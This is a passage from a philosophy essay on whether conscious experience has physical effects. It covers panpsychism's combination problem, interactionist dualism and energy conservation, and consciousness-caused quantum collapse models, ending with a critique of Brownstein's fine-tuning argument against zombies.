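4. So whether it has I1 or I2 makes no physical difference.
5. So its intrinsic property is inert.

If this is right, Russellian monists have put experience in the one part of nature that never affects anything. They can't avoid this problem by denying that quarks have intrinsic properties, as someone who thinks nature is purely structural would, because Russellian monism requires such properties.

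But this argument, like Lewis's, shows only that we could not learn from any physical measurement which property the quark has. The property could still have effects. A Russellian monist has to accept this limit on what we can know, and that physics will never provide direct evidence of experience in matter.

Even if particles' intrinsic properties have effects, it doesn't follow that our sensations do. The electrons in your brain always have their charge, so whatever underlies that charge is always there too. Because your headache comes and goes, it can't be the intrinsic quality of a single particle, and its effects can't simply be that particle's effects.

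### The combination problem

The combination problem is to explain how the simple experiences of particles, or their protophenomenal properties, could add up to the experience of a person. William James illustrated the difficulty in 1890 with twelve men who are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

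*The combination problem for panpsychism* distinguishes several versions of the problem. One is how small subjects of experience could combine into a larger one. Another is how a handful of simple qualities could produce the smell of coffee, the look of red and everything else we experience.

The problem matters for causation because, in Russellian monism, the experiences that directly cause things are those of particles. A headache helps cause those effects only if it is related to the particles' experiences in the right way, and there are two obvious ways it might be.

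On constitutive versions, the particles' experiences make up the headache as bricks make up a wall. A wall stops a ball because its bricks do, without any extra power of its own. If the headache were like this, it would have effects too, through the particles' experiences. But someone who knew where all the bricks were could work out that there was a wall, whereas we seem able to conceive of all the particles' experiences without any headache. This kind of gap led Russellian monists to reject ordinary physicalism.

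On emergent versions of panpsychism, the particles' experiences cause the headache. An effect need not be deducible from its cause, so it is no objection that we can't deduce the headache from those experiences. But the headache is then something additional, and the particles' experiences already underlie every physical process in the brain, leaving nothing for the headache to underlie. It either has no physical effects or duplicates effects that already have a sufficient cause. Dualists face the same problem.

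### Building a headache out of smaller experiences

Some defenders of constitutive panpsychism say that we overlook the ingredients of our experiences when we examine them. For example, a taste can seem simple when it is really a mixture of sweet, sour, salty, bitter and savoury. This shows how one person can overlook the ingredients of their own experience, but it doesn't explain how separate subjects' experiences could become one person's.

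Philip Goff proposed a "phenomenal bonding" relation to fill this gap. Experiences stand in this relation when someone has them together, as when you see red and blue at once. If particles' experiences were related this way, they would form a single larger experience. Goff thinks phenomenal bonding would have to be the intrinsic nature of some fundamental physical relation, such as distance. But every particle is at some distance from every other, so half a rock and some of the air around it would also have a unified experience. Mørch notes that most panpsychists find this unacceptable. Goff himself argues against the constitutive approach in *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism*.

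Panqualityists deny that particles are subjects, so they avoid the part of the combination problem about how small subjects combine. They have to explain instead how a subject arises from things that aren't subjects.

Mendelovici argues in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone* that theorists who aren't panpsychists face similar questions, such as how the sights and sounds of one moment form a single experience. She suggests that we are ignorant of some key facts about how mental things combine. She may well be right, in which case the combination problem doesn't refute panpsychism. But a physicalist such as Stoljar also appeals to ignorance, so a panpsychist who does the same can no longer claim to have explained something that physicalists can't.

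### Fusion

Seager and Mørch defend an emergent version of panpsychism on which particles' experiences fuse, as two drops of water merge into one. When particles come together in the right way in a brain, their separate experiences would cease to exist and a single experience, such as a headache, would replace them. The headache would then underlie the physical processes that the separate experiences had underlain. It would have effects of its own, because the particles' experiences would no longer be there to cause those effects instead.

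Fusion is the most direct answer to the causal problem, but as far as anyone can tell, an electron in a brain is still a separate electron. Mørch considers two responses. The first is that brains might have new physical behaviour that the physics of their parts doesn't predict, but physiologists should be able to find such behaviour, and they haven't. The second is that integrated information theory might specify when fusion happens. According to that theory, if overlapping systems have integrated information, only the one with the most is conscious, so a brain's consciousness would replace any consciousness in its parts. This doesn't require the particles to do anything unusual, but it makes the causal role of a headache depend on a disputed theory of consciousness.

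### Starting from the universe

Cosmopsychists hold that the universe as a whole is the fundamental subject and that our experiences come from its experience. Mørch reports Goff's 2017 argument that it is easier to see how a human mind could be part of a larger mind than how many tiny minds could add up to a human one. Others think it is just as hard to explain how one mind could divide as how several could combine. A universal mind would include both your headache and my lack of one, and it is unclear how it could contain a point of view that includes only your headache. The universe also doesn't look much like a unified mind, and a single particle seems far more unified.

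In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, Goff defends a "hybrid cosmopsychism" that he thinks avoids the problems of physicalism and dualism, and the versions of those problems that affect standard panpsychism. Any cosmopsychist still has to connect the universe's experience with one person's behaviour. If a cosmic experience underlies all physical events, it underlies your reaching for an aspirin, but it also underlies events unrelated to your headache. To say that your hand moved because your head hurt, a cosmopsychist has to show that your headache is a real part of the cosmic experience and that this part in particular underlies what happened in your brain.

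## Interactionist dualism and the proposal that consciousness collapses quantum states

Interactionist dualists are willing to change physics to give experience a causal role, whereas Russellian monists try to do so without changing its predictions. Interactionists hold that experience is nonphysical and affects the body, so some physical events have no sufficient physical cause. On this view, when a headache makes you reach for an aspirin, the earlier physical events in your brain were not enough by themselves to move your hand.

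Chalmers points out that interactionist dualism doesn't require a soul, because a brain might have both physical and experiential properties, with laws of nature by which each affects the other. Pierre Gassendi and Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a mind that takes up no space could act on a body that does. Chalmers replies that Newton's physics linked mass to gravity by a basic law, with no underlying mechanism, and that the laws linking experience to the brain may be basic in the same way.

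### Would a mind create energy?

A more popular objection, which goes back to Leibniz, is that a nonphysical mind would violate the conservation of energy. In *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, Cucu and Pitts (2019) state it roughly as follows:

1. If nonphysical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. Energy is conserved in brains.
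3. So nonphysical minds don't influence brains.

The energy in a brain changes constantly because the brain takes in fuel and gives off heat. Conservation of energy requires only that any change equal the net energy crossing the brain's boundary. Cucu and Pitts compare this to the number of people in a room, which (births and deaths aside) changes only when someone walks through a door.

Many dualists deny the first premise and suggest that the mind only redistributes existing energy. Cucu and Pitts think this fails because of a theorem that Emmy Noether proved in 1918, together with its converse. These results link conservation of energy to laws that are the same at all times, and conservation of momentum to laws that are the same in all places. But a mind that acts on a brain does so only at particular times and places. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019)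 gives the example of a person's soul, which, if it exists, acts in that person's body today, and not 500 years ago or on the Moon. So we should expect both conservation laws to fail where minds act.

Cucu and Pitts therefore advise dualists to deny the second premise instead, as *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* does. Leonhard Euler, who first formulated local conservation laws, was a firm interactionist who presumably understood the objection and wasn't troubled by it. A critic needs evidence about brains to defend the second premise against a dualist, but the nineteenth-century case for conservation "had more to do with steam than with brains". The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield adds that any gains or losses in the brain might be too small to measure.

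This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to refute interactionism without studying the brain, but the physiological evidence against special mental forces remains. Some interactionists have therefore looked for a gap that physics already seems to leave, and quantum mechanics may contain one.

### Superposition and measurement

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system with a wave function. An electron's wave function may include two positions at once without giving the electron either one, in which case the electron is in a superposition of the two. Each position has a number called its amplitude. When physicists measure the electron's position, they always find it in one place. Under the Born rule, the chance of finding it in a given place is the squared size of the amplitude for that place.

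In standard quantum mechanics, wave functions change in two ways. Most of the time they change smoothly and predictably, according to the Schrödinger equation. When someone makes a measurement, the wave function collapses, jumping at random to one of the possible states with probabilities given by the Born rule.

Standard quantum mechanics doesn't define "measurement", and this causes the measurement problem. Okon and Sebastián (2022), in *The Subjective-Objective Collapse Model*, show what would happen if the Schrödinger equation always held. If a device displays "up" when a particle's spin is up and "down" when its spin is down, then measuring a particle in a superposition of both puts the device in a superposition of displaying "up" and displaying "down". Anyone who looks at the device then enters a superposition of seeing "up" and seeing "down". But people who do such experiments always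 see one result.

Physicists have proposed several ways to deal with the measurement problem that give consciousness no special role. Hugh Everett proposed that every possible result of a measurement occurs, in what people now call different worlds. David Bohm proposed that the wave function guides particles that always have definite positions. Others change the Schrödinger equation so that large superpositions quickly collapse by themselves.

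### Wigner's friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner proposed in 1961 that consciousness collapses quantum states. He imagined a friend who performs a measurement in a sealed laboratory while Wigner waits outside. If the Schrödinger equation applied to everything in the laboratory, the friend would be in a superposition of having seen each result until Wigner asked what the friend had seen. Wigner called this absurd because it implied that his friend had been "in a state of suspended animation" before answering. He concluded that conscious beings must have a different role in quantum mechanics from measuring devices.

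Many writers trace the idea to John von Neumann's 1932 book on the mathematics of quantum mechanics. But von Neumann wrote that the boundary between the observer and the observed system is largely arbitrary, and *Between Myth and History* (2025) doubts that he thought consciousness causes collapse, or even that he clearly regarded collapse as a physical process. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer wrote in 1939 of "the essential role played by the consciousness of the observer". Most readers took this as a causal claim, though the philosopher Steven French has recently argued against that reading.

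Wigner later abandoned the proposal. According to *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), which calls it "discredited", he changed his mind after learning of Dieter Zeh's work on what became known as decoherence. Decoherence occurs when a large object interacts with its surroundings and the parts of its superposition stop affecting one another in any way we could detect. This explains why we never notice superposed tables, but most physicists agree it doesn't explain why only one result occurs, so Wigner's original problem remains.

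Chalmers sees some irony in the fact that philosophers reject interactionism because they think it conflicts with physics, while many physicists reject consciousness as a cause of collapse because that would be dualism. Neither group can rely on the other's reason without arguing in a circle. This removes two bad objections to Wigner's solution to the measurement problem, but it gives little positive reason to accept it, since other solutions are available.

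### Why experience can't simply refuse superposition

Chalmers and McQueen (2021) give the most detailed version of the proposal in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*. They explore the idea without endorsing it, and both also have considerable sympathy for other interpretations, especially Everett's.

Chalmers and McQueen assume that every total state of consciousness has a physical correlate, a state of the brain that occurs exactly when the person has that experience. A materialist can say that the experience and its correlate are identical, and a dualist can say that a law of nature links them. They then propose that consciousness resists superposition. Suppose an electron is in a superposition of two positions. The superposition spreads to an instrument that measures the electron, then to someone's eyes and the early stages of vision in the brain. When it reaches the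 physical correlate of an experience, the whole chain collapses, so the person sees one result and the electron has one position.

Chalmers and McQueen show that the simplest rule, on which experiences can never be in a superposition, can't be right. For a sleeper to wake up, her brain has to go from a state without experience to a state with it. Under the Schrödinger equation, this happens gradually, through superpositions that at first consist almost entirely of the unconscious state. If the rule collapses each of these superpositions immediately, it nearly always returns her to the unconscious state.

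In quantum mechanics, the chance that a system has changed after a very short time *t* is roughly (*t*/*T*)², where *T* depends on the system. If collapses occur *N* times, at equal intervals, during the period *T*, the sleeper's chance of waking at each collapse is about 1/*N*². Her chance of waking at any of them is therefore about *N* × 1/*N*², or 1/*N*, so she is less likely to wake the more often collapses occur.

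| Collapses during *T* | Chance of waking at each one | Chance of waking by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | About 10% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |

A rule that forbids consciousness from being in superposition at any moment amounts to infinitely many collapses, so an unconscious system has zero chance of becoming conscious. Physicists call this kind of freezing the quantum Zeno effect. Nobody could wake from a nap, and if the early universe contained no consciousness, none could ever have developed.

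### Gradual collapse

Chalmers and McQueen's solution is to let experiences enter superpositions but make those superpositions unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared collapse to a gambling game. Two gamblers start with $60 and $40 and toss a coin for a dollar at a time until one of them has everything. The first gambler wins 60% of such games. In Pearle's theory, the squared amplitudes in a superposition rise and fall at random in the same way until one reaches 1 and the others reach 0. Each possibility's chance of being the outcome equals its initial squared amplitude, as the Born rule requires.

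Because this takes time, a brain can move some way towards a new state before a collapse sends it back, and sometimes it collapses into the new state instead. Consciousness could also have begun this way. The universe might have spent eons in a superposition without any experience. When the physical correlate of an experience first appeared as a small part of the wave function, a collapse would nearly always have eliminated it, but with enough repetitions a collapse would eventually have selected it.

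If collapse is too fast, the Zeno effect returns, and if it is too slow, people would spend long periods in superpositions of quite different experiences. Chalmers and McQueen don't show that any speed avoids both problems.

Chalmers and McQueen also have to say what a superposed experience would be like. Someone in a superposition of seeing an object in two places would say that she saw it in one place, or would enter a superposition of saying she saw it in one place and saying she saw it in the other. Her experience would therefore differ from double vision, since people with double vision say that they see an object in two places. Chalmers and McQueen think there may be something it is like to be in such a superposition, though we could never notice or report it. They consider this a significant drawback. Allowing superposed experiences also weakens the original case for the view, since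 Wigner gave consciousness a special role because he thought such experiences were absurd.

### Does the amount of consciousness matter, or its character?

Chalmers and McQueen need a mathematical theory of consciousness to make the model precise, and they use integrated information theory as an example without endorsing it. Their model uses what they call the Q-shape, a description of how a system's parts constrain its past and future states, which the theory links to the character of the experience. The more two Q-shapes differ, the faster a superposition of them collapses. Chalmers and McQueen do not base collapse on Φ, the theory's measure of how much consciousness a system has, because different experiences may have the same Φ. For example, someone in a dark room might look at a screen that is in a superposition of blue and green. If seeing blue and seeing green involve the same amount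 of consciousness, the superposition would not collapse under a rule based on Φ.

Okon and Sebastián defend a version that uses Φ, which they first proposed in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018). Their model requires only a physical property that is consciousness or always accompanies it, so physicalists can accept it. They explain in more detail how to avoid the Zeno effect. The collapse process weakens as a system approaches a definite value of Φ and stops when the system reaches it, while ordinary Schrödinger evolution keeps changing the system's state. A single constant sets the relative strength of the two processes. In Pearle's theory, large objects collapse faster because they have more particles. The definition of Φ doesn't guarantee this, so Okon and Sebastián suggest adding the number of particles to the equation, which solves the problem but looks ad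 hoc.

They also consider that silicon and neurons might support the same experiences, in which case conscious systems might not all share a simple physical property. Okon and Sebastián reply that quantum mechanics allows us to define a quantity by collecting all the conscious states, whatever they are made of. This makes the model consistent, but a basic law that refers to such a collection would be very unlike the laws we know.

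Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, argues that the coloured screen doesn't refute models based on Φ. Brains are noisy, and blue and green evoke different memories and feelings, so the two experiences are very unlikely to have exactly the same Φ for long. A tiny difference might be enough for a rapid collapse. One could build an artificial network that handled blue and green in perfectly matching ways, but according to integrated information theory it would then have the same experience in both cases. Other networks might have equal Φ and different experiences. Kent replies that we don't know what such a network would experience in a superposition, and suggests that it might experience nothing.

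This is a good answer to the argument about the screen, at least for people. Chalmers and McQueen have another reason to prefer Q-shapes, and Kent doesn't dispute it. If collapse depends only on the amount of consciousness, it makes no difference whether an experience is of blue or green, or pleasant or painful. The same is true of the model in Kobi Kremnizer and André Ranchin's *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse* (2014), where a quantum version of integrated information controls how readily a system takes on a definite position.

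### Has anyone tested it?

These models make different predictions from standard quantum mechanics. Experimenters can detect interference between the parts of a superposition as long as it lasts, and they have done so with molecules of about 2,000 atoms. If every particle had experiences that quickly collapsed superpositions, even the simplest interference experiments would fail, so panpsychists can't easily accept the version of the model with fast collapse.

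According to integrated information theory, even very simple systems are slightly conscious. The simplest is a pair of units that keep swapping their states, so that each is on if the other was on a moment before. Chalmers and McQueen propose using a quantum computer to put such a pair into a superposition of two states with different Q-shapes. If interference appeared, either the theory or fast collapse would be wrong. In 2016 physicists built a quantum gate that was in a superposition of swapping two bits and leaving them alone. But its parts didn't feed back into one another, so it isn't conscious according to the theory, and the result doesn't test the model.

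McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, describe a circuit that would work for this test, with two photons in a loop of optical cable. The circuit is still only a proposal in the paper's March 2026 revision, so the test has apparently not been run.

McQueen and colleagues also found that the model is more complicated than it first appeared. Collapse is supposed to be faster for experiences that differ more. If a single quantity drives the collapse, each experience has a position on a line, and the speed depends on the distance between positions. But three experiences that all differ equally can't be equally far apart on a line. They can form a triangle on a plane, which requires two quantities, and four such experiences require three. The number of quantities grows quickly with the complexity of the system.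 In the latest version of integrated information theory, a network of three units can have 60 relations for the model to track, and one of five units can have more than 13,000. That version also assigns the same experience to every state of the swapping pair, so the proposed circuit wouldn't test a model based on it.

Chalmers and McQueen say it would be foolhardy to bet against larger and larger superpositions in quantum computers. If such superpositions are achieved, a defender of the model could say that collapse is slower than assumed, or that consciousness requires more integrated information. A better test would be to put an isolated person into a superposition of experiences and look for interference, but this may never be possible. Testing a simulated brain on a quantum computer might be easier, but a negative result would leave open the possibility that only biological brains cause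 collapse. Even if an experiment showed that people cause collapse, it would not show whether the cause was experience or its physical correlate.

Energy also constrains theories of this kind, because collapses tend to heat things slightly. Physicists discussing the older collapse theories have suggested looking for this effect in a large German cave that stays at 9°C all year. Measuring it in conscious systems would be much harder, but such measurements are the sort of empirical evidence that Cucu and Pitts ask critics of interactionism to find.

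### Is this the role people wanted?

Suppose you are in a superposition of experiencing red and experiencing blue. On the dualist version of Chalmers and McQueen's model, your experience collapses, say to red. Because a law keeps experiences matched to their physical correlates, your brain collapses too, and you say "I am experiencing red". The same could happen with the experience of choosing to raise your left hand rather than your right. So experience would have physical effects.

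But your experience would not change the odds. Suppose your brain's wave function gives a 70% chance that you will reach for the aspirin and a 30% chance that you won't. Your experience makes one of these happen, but the chances stay the same whatever the headache feels like. The difference between the two possible experiences affects how fast the collapse happens, but not which outcome it produces. On this model, only the physical state of the brain makes you more likely to take the aspirin, whereas most people think the pain does.

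Chalmers and McQueen describe a "quantum zombie" world, where the physical correlates of experience resist superposition by themselves and nobody has any experience. Its wave function would change just as ours does. Its inhabitants would take aspirin, write about the mystery of consciousness and say "I am conscious" with the same probabilities as we do. An ordinary computer with a pseudorandom number generator could simulate the same patterns of behaviour. (If we removed experience from our world and put nothing in its place, superpositions in the brain would no longer collapse, so the result would not be a physical duplicate of our world.)

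Chalmers and McQueen accept nearly all of this, but reply that experience is the cause in our world, and that an explanation that fits both worlds gives only the structure of what happens. Russellian monists say much the same about structural zombies. In both cases, the reply leaves the truth of our reports of experience a matter of luck. Chalmers has noted that Russellian monism can achieve much the same effect as interactionism without giving up causal closure, though interactionists avoid the combination problem.

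For consciousness to have a stronger role, the experience of acting would have to bias the outcomes of collapse. Collapses might then favour intelligent choices more often than the Born rule predicts. Chalmers and McQueen think current evidence may leave room for this, but they don't find it attractive because it gives up the simplicity of quantum mechanics.

### Would zombies need fine-tuning?

Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, argues that the Born rule *must* be modified to make room for experience. Brownstein mostly works with Bohm's theory, in which the wave function provides many possible branches and the particles follow one of them. Experience would help to steer the particles. The argument against zombies goes roughly like this:

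1. Human bodies produce accurate information about experience, for example in speech and writing.
2. If experience has no effects, this information must already have been present in the exact starting positions of the particles.
3. So the starting positions must have been fine-tuned, and a small random change to them would remove the information.
4. Starting positions as special as that are extremely unlikely.
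5. So zombies that talk as we do are extremely unlikely, and experience probably has effects.

Brownstein compares this to a billiards player who pockets every ball with one stroke. If we trace the balls backwards, we find a cue ball with an ordinary-looking position and speed, but almost any other stroke would have failed. Similarly, we could trace a world of talking zombies back to its beginning, change the particles' positions slightly and let it run again. Brownstein predicts that the zombies would no longer describe experiences.

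Brownstein also proposes this procedure as a test for consciousness in computers. If a machine's claims to be conscious disappear after a small change to its starting state, they were probably genuine. A computer made of dominoes would fail, because it gives the same answer even if someone nudges the dominoes slightly before the run. Brownstein concludes that experience could not intervene at any point in such a machine.

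The third step is the weak one. In a deterministic world, any exact outcome depends on exact starting conditions, even one in which nobody ever mentions experience, but that doesn't make the general kind of outcome rare. A slight change in the atmosphere today might prevent a particular hurricane next year, but there would still be hurricanes. Similarly, a small change might affect which zombie writes a poem about the colour red without stopping zombies from writing such poems. Alexander's account of how zombies would come to talk about colour is a reason to expect this talk to survive such changes. Brownstein assumes that talk of experience has to come from experience, much as Moody did.

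The test also gives odd results for people. Healthy adults say they are conscious when asked, almost regardless of the day or their mood. Their answer seems about as hard to disturb as the dominoes, so by Brownstein's standard it would be evidence *against* their being conscious.

Experiments could in principle distinguish Brownstein's view from Chalmers and McQueen's main model. If experience steers the particles, some events in the brain should depart from the Born probabilities, and the departures should be related to what people experience. Brownstein offers no measurements of such departures.
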